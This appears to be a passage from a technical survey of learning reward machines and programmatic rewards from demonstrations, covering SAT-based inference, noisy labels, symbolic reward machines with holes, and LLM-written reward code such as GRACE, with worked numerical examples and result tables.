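Their algorithm uses the fact that the expert's behaviour in a given state depends only on the node. If the expert behaves differently in the same state after σ and σ′, the two sequences are called a negative example and must have led to different nodes. The reverse doesn't hold, because the expert may behave identically in two different nodes.

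The search for a machine then becomes a Boolean satisfiability (SAT) problem, in which a solver looks for true-or-false values that meet a list of conditions. One variable for each combination of i, k and j states whether label k leads from node i to node j. The conditions are:

- each label leads from each node to exactly one node;
- the two sequences in a negative example end at different nodes;
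- optionally, repeating a label has no further effect, which suits tasks where it doesn't matter how long a stage lasts.

The algorithm starts with one node and adds more, one at a time, until the conditions have a solution. In the coffee example, the sequences (n) and (n, c, n) form a negative example, which rules out a one-node machine. With two nodes, the solver can let "coffee" lead from the first to the second. This pair doesn't determine the effect of "office", but the longer sequence (n, n, o, n, n) helps. By its end, the robot has visited the office without coffee and returned to the start, where the expert again usually goes left. The sequence therefore can't end at the node for "carrying coffee".

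Once the nodes and transitions are determined, the algorithm builds the product MDP and infers the rewards by ordinary IRL, using features that make each reward depend only on the node and the label.

### How much of the policy is enough

The full prefix tree policy is infinite, since label sequences can be arbitrarily long. Shehab and colleagues prove that sequences of length up to

l = |S| · u_max²

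are sufficient, where |S| is the number of MDP states and u_max the largest number of nodes allowed. To see why, imagine running the true machine and a candidate side by side in the environment. Together they have at most |S| · u_max² combined states, so a longer run must visit some combined state twice. Cutting out the loop between the two visits leaves both machines at the same final nodes. If a long pair of sequences contradicts the candidate, a short pair therefore does too.

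For the coffee task, which has 108 cells and three nodes, this depth is 972. In practice, much shorter sequences can be enough. Shehab and colleagues tested the algorithm on four tasks with γ = 0.9.

| Task | MDP states | Depth | Negative examples | SAT time | Machines found, apart from renamed nodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patrol four rooms in order | 16 | 6 | 7,264 | 0.81 s | The true one |
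| Patrol with a hallway between the rooms | 9 | 9 | 241,435 | 2.86 s | The true one |
| Stack blocks in three arrangements in order | 60 | 9 | 31,656 | 0.56 s | The true one |
| Stack blocks in two arrangements while avoiding a third | 60 | 8 | 24,763 | 0.48 s | One with three nodes, though the true one has four |

The patrol task has a theoretical depth of 256, but a depth of 6 was enough. Without the condition on repeated labels, the task produced 168,341 negative examples, and the solver took 6.97 seconds. The hallway required longer sequences because the robot now passes through it on the way to each room.

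In the last task, the robot receives a reward of 1 at every step after it completes the stack correctly. If it passes through the forbidden arrangement, it receives 0.2 once and then nothing. After either outcome, the robot's actions no longer affect its reward, so the expert acts completely at random. The algorithm found more than 1,000 consistent machines with four nodes, and the smallest machine merges success and failure into one node.

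The merged machine can still reproduce the expert's behaviour. At γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 at every step has a discounted total of 10, so the machine can instead give a single reward of 10 for success and a single reward of 0.2 for failure. But a reader can't tell from its nodes and transitions alone that one of the two outcomes is a dead end.

These results assume exact knowledge of the expert's action probabilities, but demonstrations provide only estimates. Suppose the expert goes left 70% of the time after each of two sequences, and the learner sees 50 examples of each. The two estimates will usually differ by several percentage points. If the learner treats every difference as real, it will add nodes that the true reward machine doesn't have. The journal version, *Learning Reward Machines from Partially Observed Policies* (Shehab, Aspeel and Ozay, 2025), extends the results to demonstrations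 and adds tests on a robotic arm and on data from experiments with mice.

### Learning the labels as well

A hand-written labelling function specifies which distinctions matter. In *Active Reward Machine Inference From Raw State Trajectories*, Shehab, Aspeel and Ozay (2026) infer this function together with the reward machine. The learner sees only how the expert acts after each sequence of states, and is given no rewards, labels or nodes. The SAT problem gains a variable for every possible pairing of a state with a label, and the solver looks for a function and a machine that together satisfy all the negative examples. The sufficient depth is the same as before.

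The number of state sequences grows exponentially with depth, so the algorithm doesn't try them all. It first solves the problem at a shallow depth, which leaves many candidate machines, and then looks for informative pairs of longer trajectories:

1. Take a sample of the remaining candidates.
2. Search for pairs of trajectories that end in the same state.
3. Rank the pairs by how evenly they divide the sample into candidates that send both trajectories to the same node and candidates that send them to different nodes.
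4. Query the expert's policy for the best pairs, and add a negative example wherever the behaviour differs.
5. Solve the SAT problem again, and repeat with longer trajectories.

A query rules out candidates only if the expert behaves differently after the two trajectories, because two different nodes can produce the same behaviour.

One test used a 16-cell warehouse grid, where the robot alternates between a pickup and a drop-off point and avoids a danger zone. At depth 3, more than 150,000 candidates fitted the expert's behaviour. With a sample of 100 candidates, the algorithm reached the true solution by depth 12 in all 15 trials. Choosing pairs at random produced no useful constraint even by depth 20.

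On the four-room patrol, the active method started from 1,152 candidates at depth 6. With a sample of 200, it reached the true solution by depth 13 in 96.6% of 30 trials, while random selection left 378 candidates on average.

| Patrol task | Exhaustive method | Active method |
|---|---|---|
| Depth reached | 9 | 13 |
| Negative examples | 414 million | 292,000 |
| Memory for negative examples | 24.76 GB | 0.147 GB |
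| Average total time | 7,186 s | 3,545 s |

Solving the initial problem at depth 6 took two-thirds of the active method's time, so its running time still depends heavily on the starting depth. The method also needs a source that can report exactly how the expert would act after any trajectory the algorithm selects. Shehab and colleagues describe the work as a foundation rather than a complete practical solution, and leave finite data and continuous environments to future research.

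### How much ambiguity the structure removes

The machine form strongly restricts the reward. On the coffee grid, an unrestricted reward for each action in each product state would have 1,296 unknowns, while a three-node machine with the labels "coffee", "office" and "none" has nine. When the machine is in a given node, it must give the same reward for entering any two cells with the same label, and its three nodes limit how much of the past can affect the reward. This excludes most shaping by potentials that vary from cell to cell.

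The restriction helps only if the true reward satisfies it. If the expert also dislikes a wet cell that has no label of its own, the true reward is not among the candidates. Giving every cell its own label removes most of the benefit, because a one-node machine is then an ordinary reward on cells and is just as ambiguous.

Several kinds of ambiguity remain, the most harmless of which is in naming. For the patrol task, the solver found six machines that differ only in how the three non-initial nodes are named. When the labels were also unknown, it found 36, because three of the labels could swap names too.

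Potential shaping also works for reward machines, with a potential Φ(u) for each node instead of each cell. The node and the label determine the next node u′, so the machine can always represent the added term, γΦ(u′) − Φ(u). Suppose u₁ has a potential of 0.5 and the other two nodes have 0. The reward is then 0.45 for fetching coffee, −0.05 for each step spent carrying it, and 0.5 for delivery. The return of the run shown earlier is still 0.656, but a person reading this machine might conclude that the expert values coffee for its own sake.

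This ambiguity does less harm on a new map than shaping by cell. In the two-route example, the learner gave new cells a reward of zero and so lost their shaping terms. Here the terms belong to the machine's transitions, so new cells receive them through their labels. If the discount factor stays the same, both versions of the coffee machine lead to the same optimal behaviour on every map. Parac and colleagues deliberately added such terms, giving nodes nearer to success a higher potential, and found that this sped up learning.

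Events that never occur in the original environment are more dangerous. Suppose the only corridor to the office passes the coffee machine. The robot then picks up coffee on every trip, and the expert acts the same way in every cell whether or not the robot already has some. A one-node machine that rewards reaching the office fully explains this behaviour, so on this map it is policy-equivalent to the true machine, which requires coffee first. Because the algorithm minimises the number of nodes, it will return the one-node machine. If someone then opens a second door to the office, the two machines will no longer be policy-equivalent, and the robot will arrive without coffee.

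A correct structure thus leaves fewer reward values to choose between, but the structure is also unknown. One way to choose a structure is to prefer the smallest machine, but this assumes that the task is simple, which was wrong for both the corridor and the last block-stacking task.

### Errors in the labels

Real labels come from sensors or classifiers, which make mistakes. A wrong label can make the expert appear to act differently after the same events. The SAT encoding's conditions allow no exceptions, so it would require another node to account for the difference.

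*Joint Learning of Reward Machines and Policies* (2022) studies an agent that is uncertain about the labels and updates its beliefs about them while it learns. The agent's hypothesis converges to the true reward machine if two conditions hold. First, the estimated labelling function must become exactly correct after a finite number of episodes. Second, each episode must be longer than 2^(|M|+1) · (|A| + 1) − 1 steps, where |M| is the size of the MDP and |A| that of the machine. If |M| = 16 and |A| = 4, the second condition requires more than 655,000 steps per episode, so the theorem gives little assurance in practice.

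Parac and colleagues instead accept that some labels will remain wrong. Their method, Prob-IRM, learns from the agent's own attempts rather than from an expert. Even a good sensor leaves considerable doubt about rare events. Suppose a coffee sensor is right 99% of the time, both when coffee is present and when it is absent, and 2 of the 108 cells have a coffee machine. By Bayes' rule, the probability that a detection is correct is

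(0.99 × 2/108) / (0.99 × 2/108 + 0.01 × 106/108) ≈ 0.65

After one detection, the agent therefore assigns a probability of about 0.65 to u₁ and 0.35 to u₀. It chooses its actions based on these probabilities and its position. Its reward at each step is the increase in the probability of success minus the increase in the probability of failure.

To learn the machine, Prob-IRM draws ten possible label sequences from each noisy record. A logic-based learner then searches for a machine, trading off simplicity against the number of sequences left unexplained. Sequences that come up often count for more, so an occasional sensor error does not necessarily add a node. The agent learns a new machine when its beliefs at the end of recent runs do not match the actual outcomes well enough.

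Parac and colleagues tested the method on three office tasks and three tasks in which the agent must touch moving coloured balls in a set order. Sensor confidence, the probability that a reading is correct, was 1.0, 0.9 or 0.8. In the main tests, only the sensor for the first required event was noisy, except in a task where coffee and mail could come in either order, which had two noisy sensors.

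Prob-IRM generally performed about as well as an agent with a correct hand-written machine, although it often took longer to learn. The exception was a task that required visiting four locations in order, where one difficult set of maps lowered its performance at a confidence of 0.8. An earlier method that treats every label as correct did well on the office tasks with perfect sensors but much worse with noisy ones. A recurrent neural network, which has memory but no explicit machine, failed on all the office tasks and solved two of the three ball tasks, but more slowly.

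When all the sensors in the coffee task were noisy, Prob-IRM did better than the agent with the correct machine. False detections of coffee and the office gradually raised that agent's belief that it had finished, which could end the run too early. The machine Prob-IRM learned accumulated this false belief more slowly. With noisy labels, the machine that leads to the best performance may therefore differ from the one that defines the task. Such a machine is useful for control but is a less reliable description of the goal.

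Prob-IRM assumes that each sensor's errors are independent of the others' and that the agent always knows whether a run has succeeded, failed or not yet finished. The rewards are fixed in advance at 1 for success, −1 for failure and 0 otherwise, so the method learns only the machine's structure. With symbolic reward machines, by contrast, a designer supplies the structure and the learner fills in the unknown reward values.

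## Symbolic reward machines: learning the reward values in a given structure

A designer often knows the order of the subtasks but not how much reward each one should earn. In *A Hierarchical Bayesian Approach to Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Symbolic Reward Machine*, Zhou and Li (2022) let the designer draw the machine and leave the reward values unspecified, then learn them from demonstrations. Their symbolic reward machine (SRM) extends the ordinary reward machine by allowing transitions to test conditions on the whole run so far and rewards to be formulas that contain unknown values, called holes.

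### The KeyCorridor task

The running example comes from MiniGrid, a collection of small grid worlds. In the KeyCorridor task, a key lies in one room and a target object lies behind a locked door. The agent has to open doors until it finds the key, unlock the door, and drop the key so that it can pick up the target. It sees at most the 7 by 7 tiles in front of it, and walls and closed doors block its view. The environment gives a reward only for picking up the target, so an agent that explores at random almost never receives one.

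Rewards for the intermediate steps should help. Zhou and Li drew an ordinary reward machine with eight reward values and set them by hand:

| Event | Reward |
|---|---|
| Pick up the target | 1 |
| Unlock the door | 0.5 |
| Open a door | 0.1 |
| Drop the key after unlocking | 0.1 |
| Close a door | −0.1 |
| Pick up the key again after unlocking | −0.1 |
| The two remaining events | 0 |

After 5 million steps of training with this machine, the agents still couldn't do the task. Zhou and Li then kept the same values but added counts of certain events, along with conditions that use the counts, and the agents did better. Changing two values by hand, to 0.1 for finding the key and 0 for dropping it, improved the results again. The values their algorithm learned from demonstrations worked best.

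### How subtask rewards go wrong

An agent that earns a reward for a subtask may repeat it instead of moving on, as with the endless trips to the coffee machine. Suppose opening a door earns ?5 = 0.5, closing one earns ?8 = −0.1, and reaching the target earns 1. An agent that keeps opening and closing the same door gains 0.4 per cycle, so three cycles earn more than reaching the target. With the paper's discount factor of 0.99 and no time limit, doing this forever has a return of about 20.

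The constraint ?5 + ?8 ≤ 0 prevents the agent from accumulating reward by repeatedly opening and closing a door. If a door starts closed, the agent can open it at most once more than it closes it, so the total reward from that door never exceeds ?5.

The hand-set values in the table already satisfy this constraint, because 0.1 − 0.1 = 0, but the ordinary machine still failed, so blocking the cycle is not enough to make the rewards useful. The agent can still collect 0.1 at each new door, and Zhou and Li warn that it may seek out doors to open. But if opening doors carries a penalty, the agent may stop exploring and never find the key.

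Their solution is to limit the total. Until the agent finds the key, the machine counts how many times the agent has opened a door, including the present time. Call this number n. The machine pays ?5 only while

n(?5 − ?8) < ?2

where ?2 is the reward for finding the key. When the agent finds the key, the machine pays ?2 minus everything it has already paid for doors.

If ?2 = 1, ?5 = 0.1 and ?8 = −0.1, the condition becomes 0.2n < 1, so the machine rewards only the first four openings. An agent that opens four doors receives 0.4 for the doors and 0.6 for the key, while one that finds the key behind the first door receives 0.1 and then 0.9. Ignoring discounting and any penalties for closing doors, both receive 1 in total, because the machine deducts the door rewards from the reward for the key. An agent that never finds the key keeps its door rewards, but the limit ensures that they always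 total less than the reward for the key. The machine applies the same scheme to doors that the agent opens between finding the key and unlocking the target's room.

Penalties can also backfire when they add up. In DoorKey, a simpler task with one locked door, an agent that is penalized every time it closes the door may learn to avoid the door altogether. The DoorKey machine therefore stops adding penalties once their total would outweigh the reward for unlocking the door.

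### Holes and concretization

Zhou and Li define an SRM as a tuple with six parts:

- Q, a set of nodes;
- Ψ, a set of predicates, each of which is true or false of a trajectory;
- R, a set of reward expressions, each of which turns a trajectory into a number;
- δ, a set of transition rules (q, ψ, r, q′);
- q₀, the initial node;
- Acc, the set of accepting nodes.

At each step, the machine tests the rules that start from its current node q. If a rule's predicate ψ is true of the trajectory so far, the machine outputs the value of r and moves to q′. If no rule applies, it stays in q and outputs a fixed reward such as 0. The machine is deterministic if at most one rule can apply at a time.

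In the KeyCorridor machine, one such rule starts and ends at the node "before finding the key". Its predicate is "the agent has just opened a door, and n(?5 − ?8) < ?2", and its reward expression is ?5. This rule has holes in both the predicate and the reward.

Because the machine has access to the whole trajectory, each state of the product MDP includes that trajectory. The product can therefore have infinitely many states even if the original MDP is finite. The agent observes only the grid, not the machine's node, so Zhou and Li tried policies with and without a recurrent memory and reported whichever did better on each task.

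The concretization problem consists of an SRM with holes, a set of allowed values for each hole, and a constraint c on the values. Filling every hole with a number gives a concrete machine, which is admissible if its numbers satisfy c. For KeyCorridor, the constraint combines nine conditions. They include the following:

- no other value may exceed the reward for the target;
- finding the key, unlocking the door and opening doors must not have negative rewards, and closing a door must not have a positive one;
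- dropping the key before using it must cost at least as much as finding it earned;
- picking up the used key again must cost at least as much as dropping it earned;
- ?5 − ?8 must be at most ?2.

The last condition comes from the paper's appendix. The list there omits ?5 + ?8 ≤ 0, which the main text gives as an example of the constraints for this task. With ?5 = 0.5, ?8 = −0.1 and ?2 = 1, the appendix's condition holds even though each cycle of opening and closing earns 0.4. The count prevents the agent from exploiting this, because it allows only one opening to be rewarded. The appendix's condition keeps the limit from being so tight that even the first opening earns nothing, except in the borderline case where the condition's two sides are equal.

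Many admissible machines are useless for training an agent. The demonstrations serve to pick a good one.

### Inferring the values

The machine can't simply replace the neural network in an adversarial method such as AIRL, with the holes adjusted by gradient descent, because its output isn't a differentiable function of the holes. In the example above, four openings earn 0.4 in total. Lowering ?5 slightly, from 0.1 to 0.099, changes the condition for the fifth opening to 0.995 < 1, so the machine now rewards five openings and the total jumps to 0.495, which can't be predicted from a derivative calculated at 0.1.

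Zhou and Li instead place the machine inside a probabilistic model with several layers, which is why they call the approach hierarchical.

1. A sampler q, itself a small neural network, outputs a mean and a variance for each hole. Drawing from these normal distributions gives a concrete machine l.
2. The machine l reads a trajectory and outputs a reward for each step.
3. A noisy reward equals the machine's reward plus a random number ε, drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1.
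4. A discriminator uses the noisy reward to judge whether the trajectory came from the expert or from the agent.

The aim is to find the machines under which the discriminator most probably labels every trajectory correctly. Computing that probability exactly would require integrating over all possible noisy rewards. The algorithm therefore introduces a neural reward f, which is differentiable, and uses it to generate the noisy rewards. The discriminator has the same form as AIRL's, with the noise added:

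D(s, a) = exp(f(s, a) + ε) / (exp(f(s, a) + ε) + π(a | s))

where π is the agent's policy. This leads to a lower bound on the quantity of interest, which the algorithm tries to maximise:

J_adv(f) − J_soft(q, f) − J_con(q)

J_adv is the usual adversarial objective, which is high when f separates the expert's behaviour from the agent's. J_soft measures how much the neural reward differs from the machine's reward. It is proportional to the squared difference between the two, summed over the steps of a trajectory and averaged over trajectories and over machines drawn from q. J_con measures how far the sampler departs from the prior, which treats all admissible values as equally likely and gives all others zero probability.

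The neural reward f connects the machine to the discriminator. The discriminator trains f, and J_soft trains the sampler to imitate the rewards f gives. J_soft also pulls f towards rewards the machine can produce.

The sampler still has to learn from J_soft without differentiating the machine. It uses what is known as the log-derivative trick. Suppose the only hole is the reward for opening a door, the neural reward for that action is 0.5, and the sampler currently has mean 0 and variance 1. Take two draws, 1 and −1. If the loss is half the squared difference from 0.5, the draws have losses of 0.125 and 1.125. The trick multiplies each loss by the slope of the draw's log-probability with respect to the mean, which here equals the draw itself, and averages the results:

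(0.125 × 1 + 1.125 × (−1)) / 2 = −0.5

Descending this gradient raises the mean towards 0.5. The calculation needs only the machine's outputs, so the jumps don't matter. In the experiments, the sampler drew 16 machines at a time.

J_con also needs an approximation, because a normal distribution gives some probability to every number, including inadmissible ones, which makes the exact J_con infinite. Zhou and Li replace it with a penalty that stays constant while the sampler's mean satisfies the constraints and increases with the size of any violation. They add a term that keeps the variance from collapsing. The penalty is differentiable because they consider only linear constraints, such as ?5 + ?8 ≤ 0.

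The algorithm repeats the following loop:

1. Run the current policy to collect trajectories.
2. Calculate their rewards with the most likely machine, whose holes equal the sampler's means.
3. Improve the policy on these rewards with an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm.
4. Draw a batch of machines from the sampler and calculate their rewards on the agent's and the expert's trajectories.
5. Update the neural reward so that it separates the expert from the agent while staying close to the machines' rewards.
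6. Update the sampler so that its machines match the neural reward and its mean satisfies the constraints.

The policy never trains on the neural reward directly, so errors in f can affect the policy only through the few numbers in the holes.

Running 16 machines on every trajectory would be slow, because some of them search through past events. The counts of events don't depend on the holes, so the algorithm computes them once per trajectory and then inserts the 16 sets of values.

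### What the learned numbers mean

Zhou and Li prove that the added noise doesn't change the solution of the adversarial game. As in AIRL's first version, there is a saddle point where the agent's policy equals the expert's and f is the logarithm of the expert's action probabilities. The theorem doesn't show that training reaches this point, and it covers only the game between f and the policy, without the pull from the machine. When training goes well, the holes are fitted to these log probabilities.

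For example, suppose an expert opens a door with probability 0.9 where that is useful, closes one with probability 0.01, and takes each ordinary step with probability 0.5. The logarithms of these probabilities are −0.105, −4.605 and −0.693. The machine gives ordinary steps a reward of 0, but f is never positive, so the sampler also learns a constant that shifts the machine's rewards during the comparison. With a shift of 0.693, the best values are about 0.59 for opening a door and −3.91 for closing one.

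These values reflect how often the expert takes each action compared with an ordinary step. If the expert always unlocks the door and always picks up the target when it can, both events get 0.693, although only the target matters for its own sake. The constraint that no value may exceed the target's reward adds some of the information missing from the demonstrations, but it still allows the two values to be equal. The values in a learned SRM may therefore not reflect the expert's preferences. Zhou and Li evaluate them by how well they work for training an agent.

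### Results on three tasks

The experiments used three MiniGrid tasks with randomly placed objects and doors. The algorithm learned the reward values on a small map, and new agents then trained on larger maps with the finished machine.

| Task | Goal | Holes | Small map | Larger maps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DoorKey | Unlock a door and reach a tile | 5 | 8 × 8 | 16 × 16 |
| KeyCorridor | Find a key and fetch an object from a locked room | 8 | 7 × 7 | 10 × 10 and 16 × 16 |
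| ObstructedMaze | Fetch a ball from a locked room, with keys hidden in boxes and other balls blocking the locked doors | 12 | 2 rooms | 9 rooms |

Each task came with 10 demonstrations. Zhou and Li tried training the policy with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, and with AGAC, which adds a bonus for exploration. They measured performance by the environment's default reward, which an agent earns only by finishing the task.

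On all three small maps, the algorithm reached higher returns with fewer interactions than PPO or AGAC did with the default reward. GAIL and GAN-GCL, another adversarial IRL method, received the same demonstrations but ended with returns close to zero on every task. RIDE, which rewards an agent for actions that change its surroundings, also failed. With one demonstration instead of 10, the algorithm still reached an average return of at least 0.8 on DoorKey and KeyCorridor and at least 0.7 on ObstructedMaze.

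The comparison with GAIL and GAN-GCL doesn't show how much the learning contributed. Those methods had to find a reward for every situation from 10 recordings, while the SRM already contained the stages of the task, the relevant events, the limits on repeated rewards and the signs of most of the values. PPO and AGAC with the default reward also lacked this information. The SRM had only 5 to 12 numbers left to learn, so it isn't surprising that a single demonstration was enough.

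A better test keeps the machine and changes only the values. An appendix to the paper does this for two tasks, with three random sets of values per task that satisfy all the constraints. On the 16 × 16 DoorKey map, agents trained with random values did better than those with the default reward, but much worse than those with the learned values. On the 10 × 10 KeyCorridor map, agents failed completely with all three random sets and succeeded with the learned values. The learned values also did better on the small KeyCorridor map than the two sets chosen by hand. Learning the values therefore helped beyond what the structure and constraints provided, at least on KeyCorridor. However, three random sets and two chosen by hand are a weak standard, and an engineer who tuned the values using as many interactions as the algorithm might have found equally good ones.

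Transfer to larger maps worked for all three tasks. The main text reports that agents with the learned KeyCorridor machine needed significantly fewer interactions than agents with the default reward, but the appendix describes the numbers as comparable for AGAC on the 10 × 10 map, so the benefit there may have been small.

For ObstructedMaze, Zhou and Li designed three machines. The most elaborate one revises past rewards whenever the agent unlocks a door. It goes back over the stored steps since the previous unlocking, cancels the small rewards it gave for handling boxes, keys and balls, and rewards only the steps that led to the unlocking, such as opening the box that held the right key. This machine performed best of the three in the two-room maze and worst in the nine-room maze, possibly because its rewards became too rare there. The main transfer result uses one of the simpler machines.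 A designer who chose a machine by its performance in the two-room maze would have picked the worst one for the nine-room maze, and the algorithm can't correct that choice because it doesn't change the machine's structure.

### What the constraints do and don't ensure

With the constraints removed, the algorithm still found a good policy on DoorKey but needed more interactions, and it failed on KeyCorridor and ObstructedMaze. The demonstrations alone were not enough to find useful reward values for the machines in those two tasks, which fits the observation that the expert's action probabilities don't rank the subtasks by importance.

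Zhou and Li also dropped every condition that relates one hole to another, including ?5 + ?8 ≤ 0, and kept only constraints on signs, such as ?5 ≥ 0 and ?8 ≤ 0. The algorithm reached similar returns on both of the harder tasks and needed fewer interactions on KeyCorridor. They conclude that the stricter constraints had excluded some good values. The rule against profitable cycles was not essential in these tests, presumably because the counts already limited what an agent could gain by repeating a subtask.

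The constraints restrict the rewards but do not guarantee safety, because an agent can behave badly under rewards that satisfy all of them. Suppose a designer adds a hole for stepping into lava and requires its value to be negative. The algorithm assigns it −0.2 and assigns 1 to reaching the target. A short route crosses lava at step 5 and reaches the target at step 10, while the safe route takes 40 steps. With γ = 0.99, the short route has a discounted return of 0.99¹⁰ − 0.2 × 0.99⁵ ≈ 0.71 and the safe route 0.99⁴⁰ ≈ 0.67, so the best policy crosses the lava. A larger penalty would prevent this on this map, but on another map with a longer detour, the best policy could cross the lava again.

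The algorithm also enforces the constraints only through a penalty, so the final machine could still violate one. In practice, the penalty has a weight of 100 million, and a designer can check the finished values against the constraints directly. Checking whether the agent's behaviour is acceptable is much harder, because the behaviour depends on the policy and the environment as well as the reward.

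### Learning more of the machine

More recent work has tried to learn parts of the machine that Zhou and Li leave to the designer.

| Work | Supplied in advance | Inferred | Source of information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhou and Li | Nodes, transition rules and constraints | Values of the holes | A few demonstrations |
| Topper and colleagues | Labels, number of nodes and possible reward values | Transitions and their rewards | Demonstrations |
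| Shehab and colleagues | Labels and a limit on the number of nodes | Transitions and their rewards | The expert's policy or demonstrations |
| Krug and Neider | The general form of the conditions | Nodes, conditions and rewards | Rewards observed during training |

*Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Non-Markovian Rewards* (Topper, Velasquez and Atia, 2024) applies Bayesian IRL to ordinary reward machines. Each candidate machine specifies, for every node and label, the next node and a reward from a known list. To evaluate a candidate, the algorithm runs it on the labels the expert saw to find its node at each step. It then solves the product MDP and calculates the probability of the expert's actions. The prior favours transitions that stay in the same node and give no reward.

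The algorithm looks for the single most probable machine, because averaging over machines, as Ramachandran and Amir did over rewards, makes little sense. It uses simulated annealing, a random search that accepts many changes for the worse at first and fewer later. The search got stuck when it changed one transition at a time, because a better machine often differs in several places. Topper and colleagues therefore let each step change many entries at first and gradually reduced the number.

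Topper and colleagues tested the method on three grid worlds. In one, a robot earns a reward of 1 for delivering weak coffee to the office and 2 for strong coffee. The demonstrations came from a noisy expert who averaged 1.37, and an agent trained on the inferred machine averaged 2.0. The agent can outperform the expert because it optimises the inferred reward without the expert's random mistakes. The largest machine had four nodes, and the tests used the same maps as the demonstrations, so they don't show whether the inferred rewards transfer. The abstract's claim that the method compares favourably with an earlier one for rewards of 0 or 1 refers to computing time. Topper and colleagues did not run the earlier method but estimated that it would take weeks or months on these problems.

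Krug and Neider (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Symbolic Reward Machines*, object that Zhou and Li's method requires a designer to specify a new structure for every task. They also consider its definition too permissive, since a reward expression that can read the whole trajectory could in principle make the machine unnecessary. They use the name "symbolic reward machine" for a more limited device. Its conditions are formulas about the current state only, such as "x is at least 2 and less than 3", and each transition has a constant reward. If the MDP is finite, its product with the machine is again finite, and Q-learning converges to an optimal policy under its usual assumptions.

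The LSRM algorithm starts with a single-node machine. Whenever the environment gives a reward that the machine didn't predict, the algorithm stores that run and uses a constraint solver to find a machine with the fewest nodes that fits all the stored runs. In one version, the solver also fills in the boundaries in the conditions, which amounts to placing the holes in the predicates instead of the rewards.

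One test task was to visit two offices in order and return to the start, with rewards of 1, 2 and 10. On a grid, LSRM learned an optimal policy and a machine that gave the right reward on every possible run. In a continuous version of the same building, LSRM placed the edges of the first office within about 0.002 units of their true positions and learned a good but not optimal policy. Q-learning without a machine did poorly on the grid, and a neural network that saw the last 100 states did poorly in the continuous version.

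LSRM can't replace Zhou and Li's algorithm for IRL, because it needs to observe the true rewards, which demonstrations don't include. The restriction to the current state also makes some of the earlier machines awkward to express. In the KeyCorridor example with a limit of four rewarded doors, the single node "before finding the key" would have to be split into five, one for each number of doors rewarded so far, from zero to four. The limit depends on the values of the holes, so different values would require a different number of nodes.

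## Rewards written as programs or short feature lists

A symbolic reward machine is close to a small computer program, because its rules test conditions and evaluate formulas. Some researchers instead write the reward as an ordinary program or as a formula over a few named features, partly because people can read such a reward and may notice its mistakes.

### A program with holes

Before they turned to symbolic reward machines, Zhou and Li (2021), in *Programmatic Reward Design by Example*, had a designer write a reward program and leave the numbers blank. The program takes the list of steps so far and returns a reward for each one. In DoorKey, the agent must fetch a key, unlock a door and reach a green tile. The program sets the reward for the latest step roughly as follows:

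```
reach the goal    ->  ?1
unlock the door   ->  ?2
close the door    ->  0 if ?2 + n * ?3 < 0, otherwise ?3
pick up the key   ->  0 if the door has been unlocked, otherwise ?4
drop the key      ->  0 if the door has been unlocked, otherwise ?5
anything else     ->  0
```

Here n is the number of times the agent has closed the door, including the current closing. With ?2 = 0.5 and ?3 = −0.1, the program penalises the first five closings and ignores the rest. Programs can also represent ordinary reward machines by storing the current node in a variable.

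As with symbolic reward machines, the designer adds constraints, such as ?4 + ?5 ≤ 0 for picking up and dropping the key, and demonstrations then determine the values. A sampler again proposes values for the holes, and a neural reward f helps to judge them. But here the program competes with f directly. The discriminator estimates the probability that a step came from the expert as

exp f / (exp f + exp l)

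where l is the program's reward for that step. Training adjusts f to make this estimate accurate, and adjusts the sampler to produce programs that make it wrong. If the two rewards become equal, the estimate is ½ everywhere.

The comparison needs trajectories from an agent that follows the candidate program, but training a new agent for every candidate would be slow. The algorithm therefore reuses trajectories from the current policy and weights each one in proportion to exp(l(τ))/π(τ), where l(τ) is the program's total reward and π(τ) is the probability that the policy's choices produce the trajectory. Suppose one trajectory wanders without reaching the goal and has probability 0.2 and total reward 0, while another reaches the goal and has probability 0.02 and total reward 1.5. Their weights are 5 and 224, so the rare success makes up 98% of the estimate. In long runs, π(τ) is a product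 of many probabilities, and a single trajectory can also dominate the estimate.

The experiments used the same three MiniGrid tasks as the work on symbolic reward machines, and the results were broadly similar. One exception was ObstructedMaze, where performance held up when the number of demonstrations fell from ten to six but dropped sharply with fewer than six.

As in the later work, Zhou and Li tried random values that satisfied all the constraints. On the largest ObstructedMaze map, agents trained with these values at first kept pace with those trained with the learned values, but their performance tended to decline as training continued, which didn't happen with the learned values. The programs differed only in their numbers, so a reader who checked the structure and the constraints would have approved all of them.

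### Code written by a language model

In GRACE, a method from Apple, a language model writes the whole program. Sapora, Hjelm and colleagues (2026), in *GRACE*, give the model expert trajectories and random ones but, in their experiments, no description of the environment. The method works as follows:

1. The language model writes an initial set of reward functions in Python.
2. The algorithm picks functions to revise, favouring those with higher fitness. For each one, it shows the model the code, a sample of states that the code scored badly, and the rewards it gave them.
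3. The model returns a revised function. The algorithm keeps the best functions and repeats step 2, for up to 100 generations.
4. Optionally, a reinforcement learning algorithm trains an agent on the best function. The agent's trajectories join the negative examples, and the search resumes.

The fitness of a reward r comes from AIRL:

f(r) = E_expert[log D(s)] + E_negative[log(1 − D(s))], with D(s) = exp r(s) / (exp r(s) + π(a | s))

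If π = 0.5, a function that gives 2 to an expert state and −2 to a negative one has a fitness of about −0.30, while a function that gives 0 to both has −1.50. The formula can never exceed zero, yet Sapora and colleagues report fitness values of 1.0. They say this value means that the function ranks every expert state above every negative one, so it appears to be an accuracy.

BabyAI is a set of grid tasks with written instructions. With eight expert trajectories per task, the search reached an accuracy of 1.0 on unseen trajectories in all 20 tasks. The next table shows how often agents completed the task after 10 million training steps. PPO trained on the true reward, and GAIL had 2,000 expert trajectories per task.

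| BabyAI task | PPO, true reward | GAIL | GRACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open two doors | 1.00 | 0.37 | 1.00 |
| Go to a door | 0.74 | 0.37 | 0.99 |
| Pick up an object at a given location | 0.21 | 0.00 | 0.26 |
| Open the door that matches the key | 0.79 | 0.20 | 0.35 |
| Swap two balls between rooms | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| All tasks with a single reward | 0.95 | 0.31 | 0.92 |

Agents trained on GRACE's code can outperform those trained on the true reward because the code also rewards partial progress. GRACE had an advantage in the comparison with GAIL because its code reads a grid of object and colour codes, while GAIL's reward model had to interpret images. High accuracy on recorded states isn't enough to make a reward good for training. On the matching-door task, GRACE's code separated expert from negative states perfectly, but agents trained on it succeeded less than half as often as those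 trained on the true reward.

On four simulated robots in MuJoCo, a physics simulator, the search added the agents' own trajectories ten times and needed about 2,000 calls to the language model per task. The table gives average returns.

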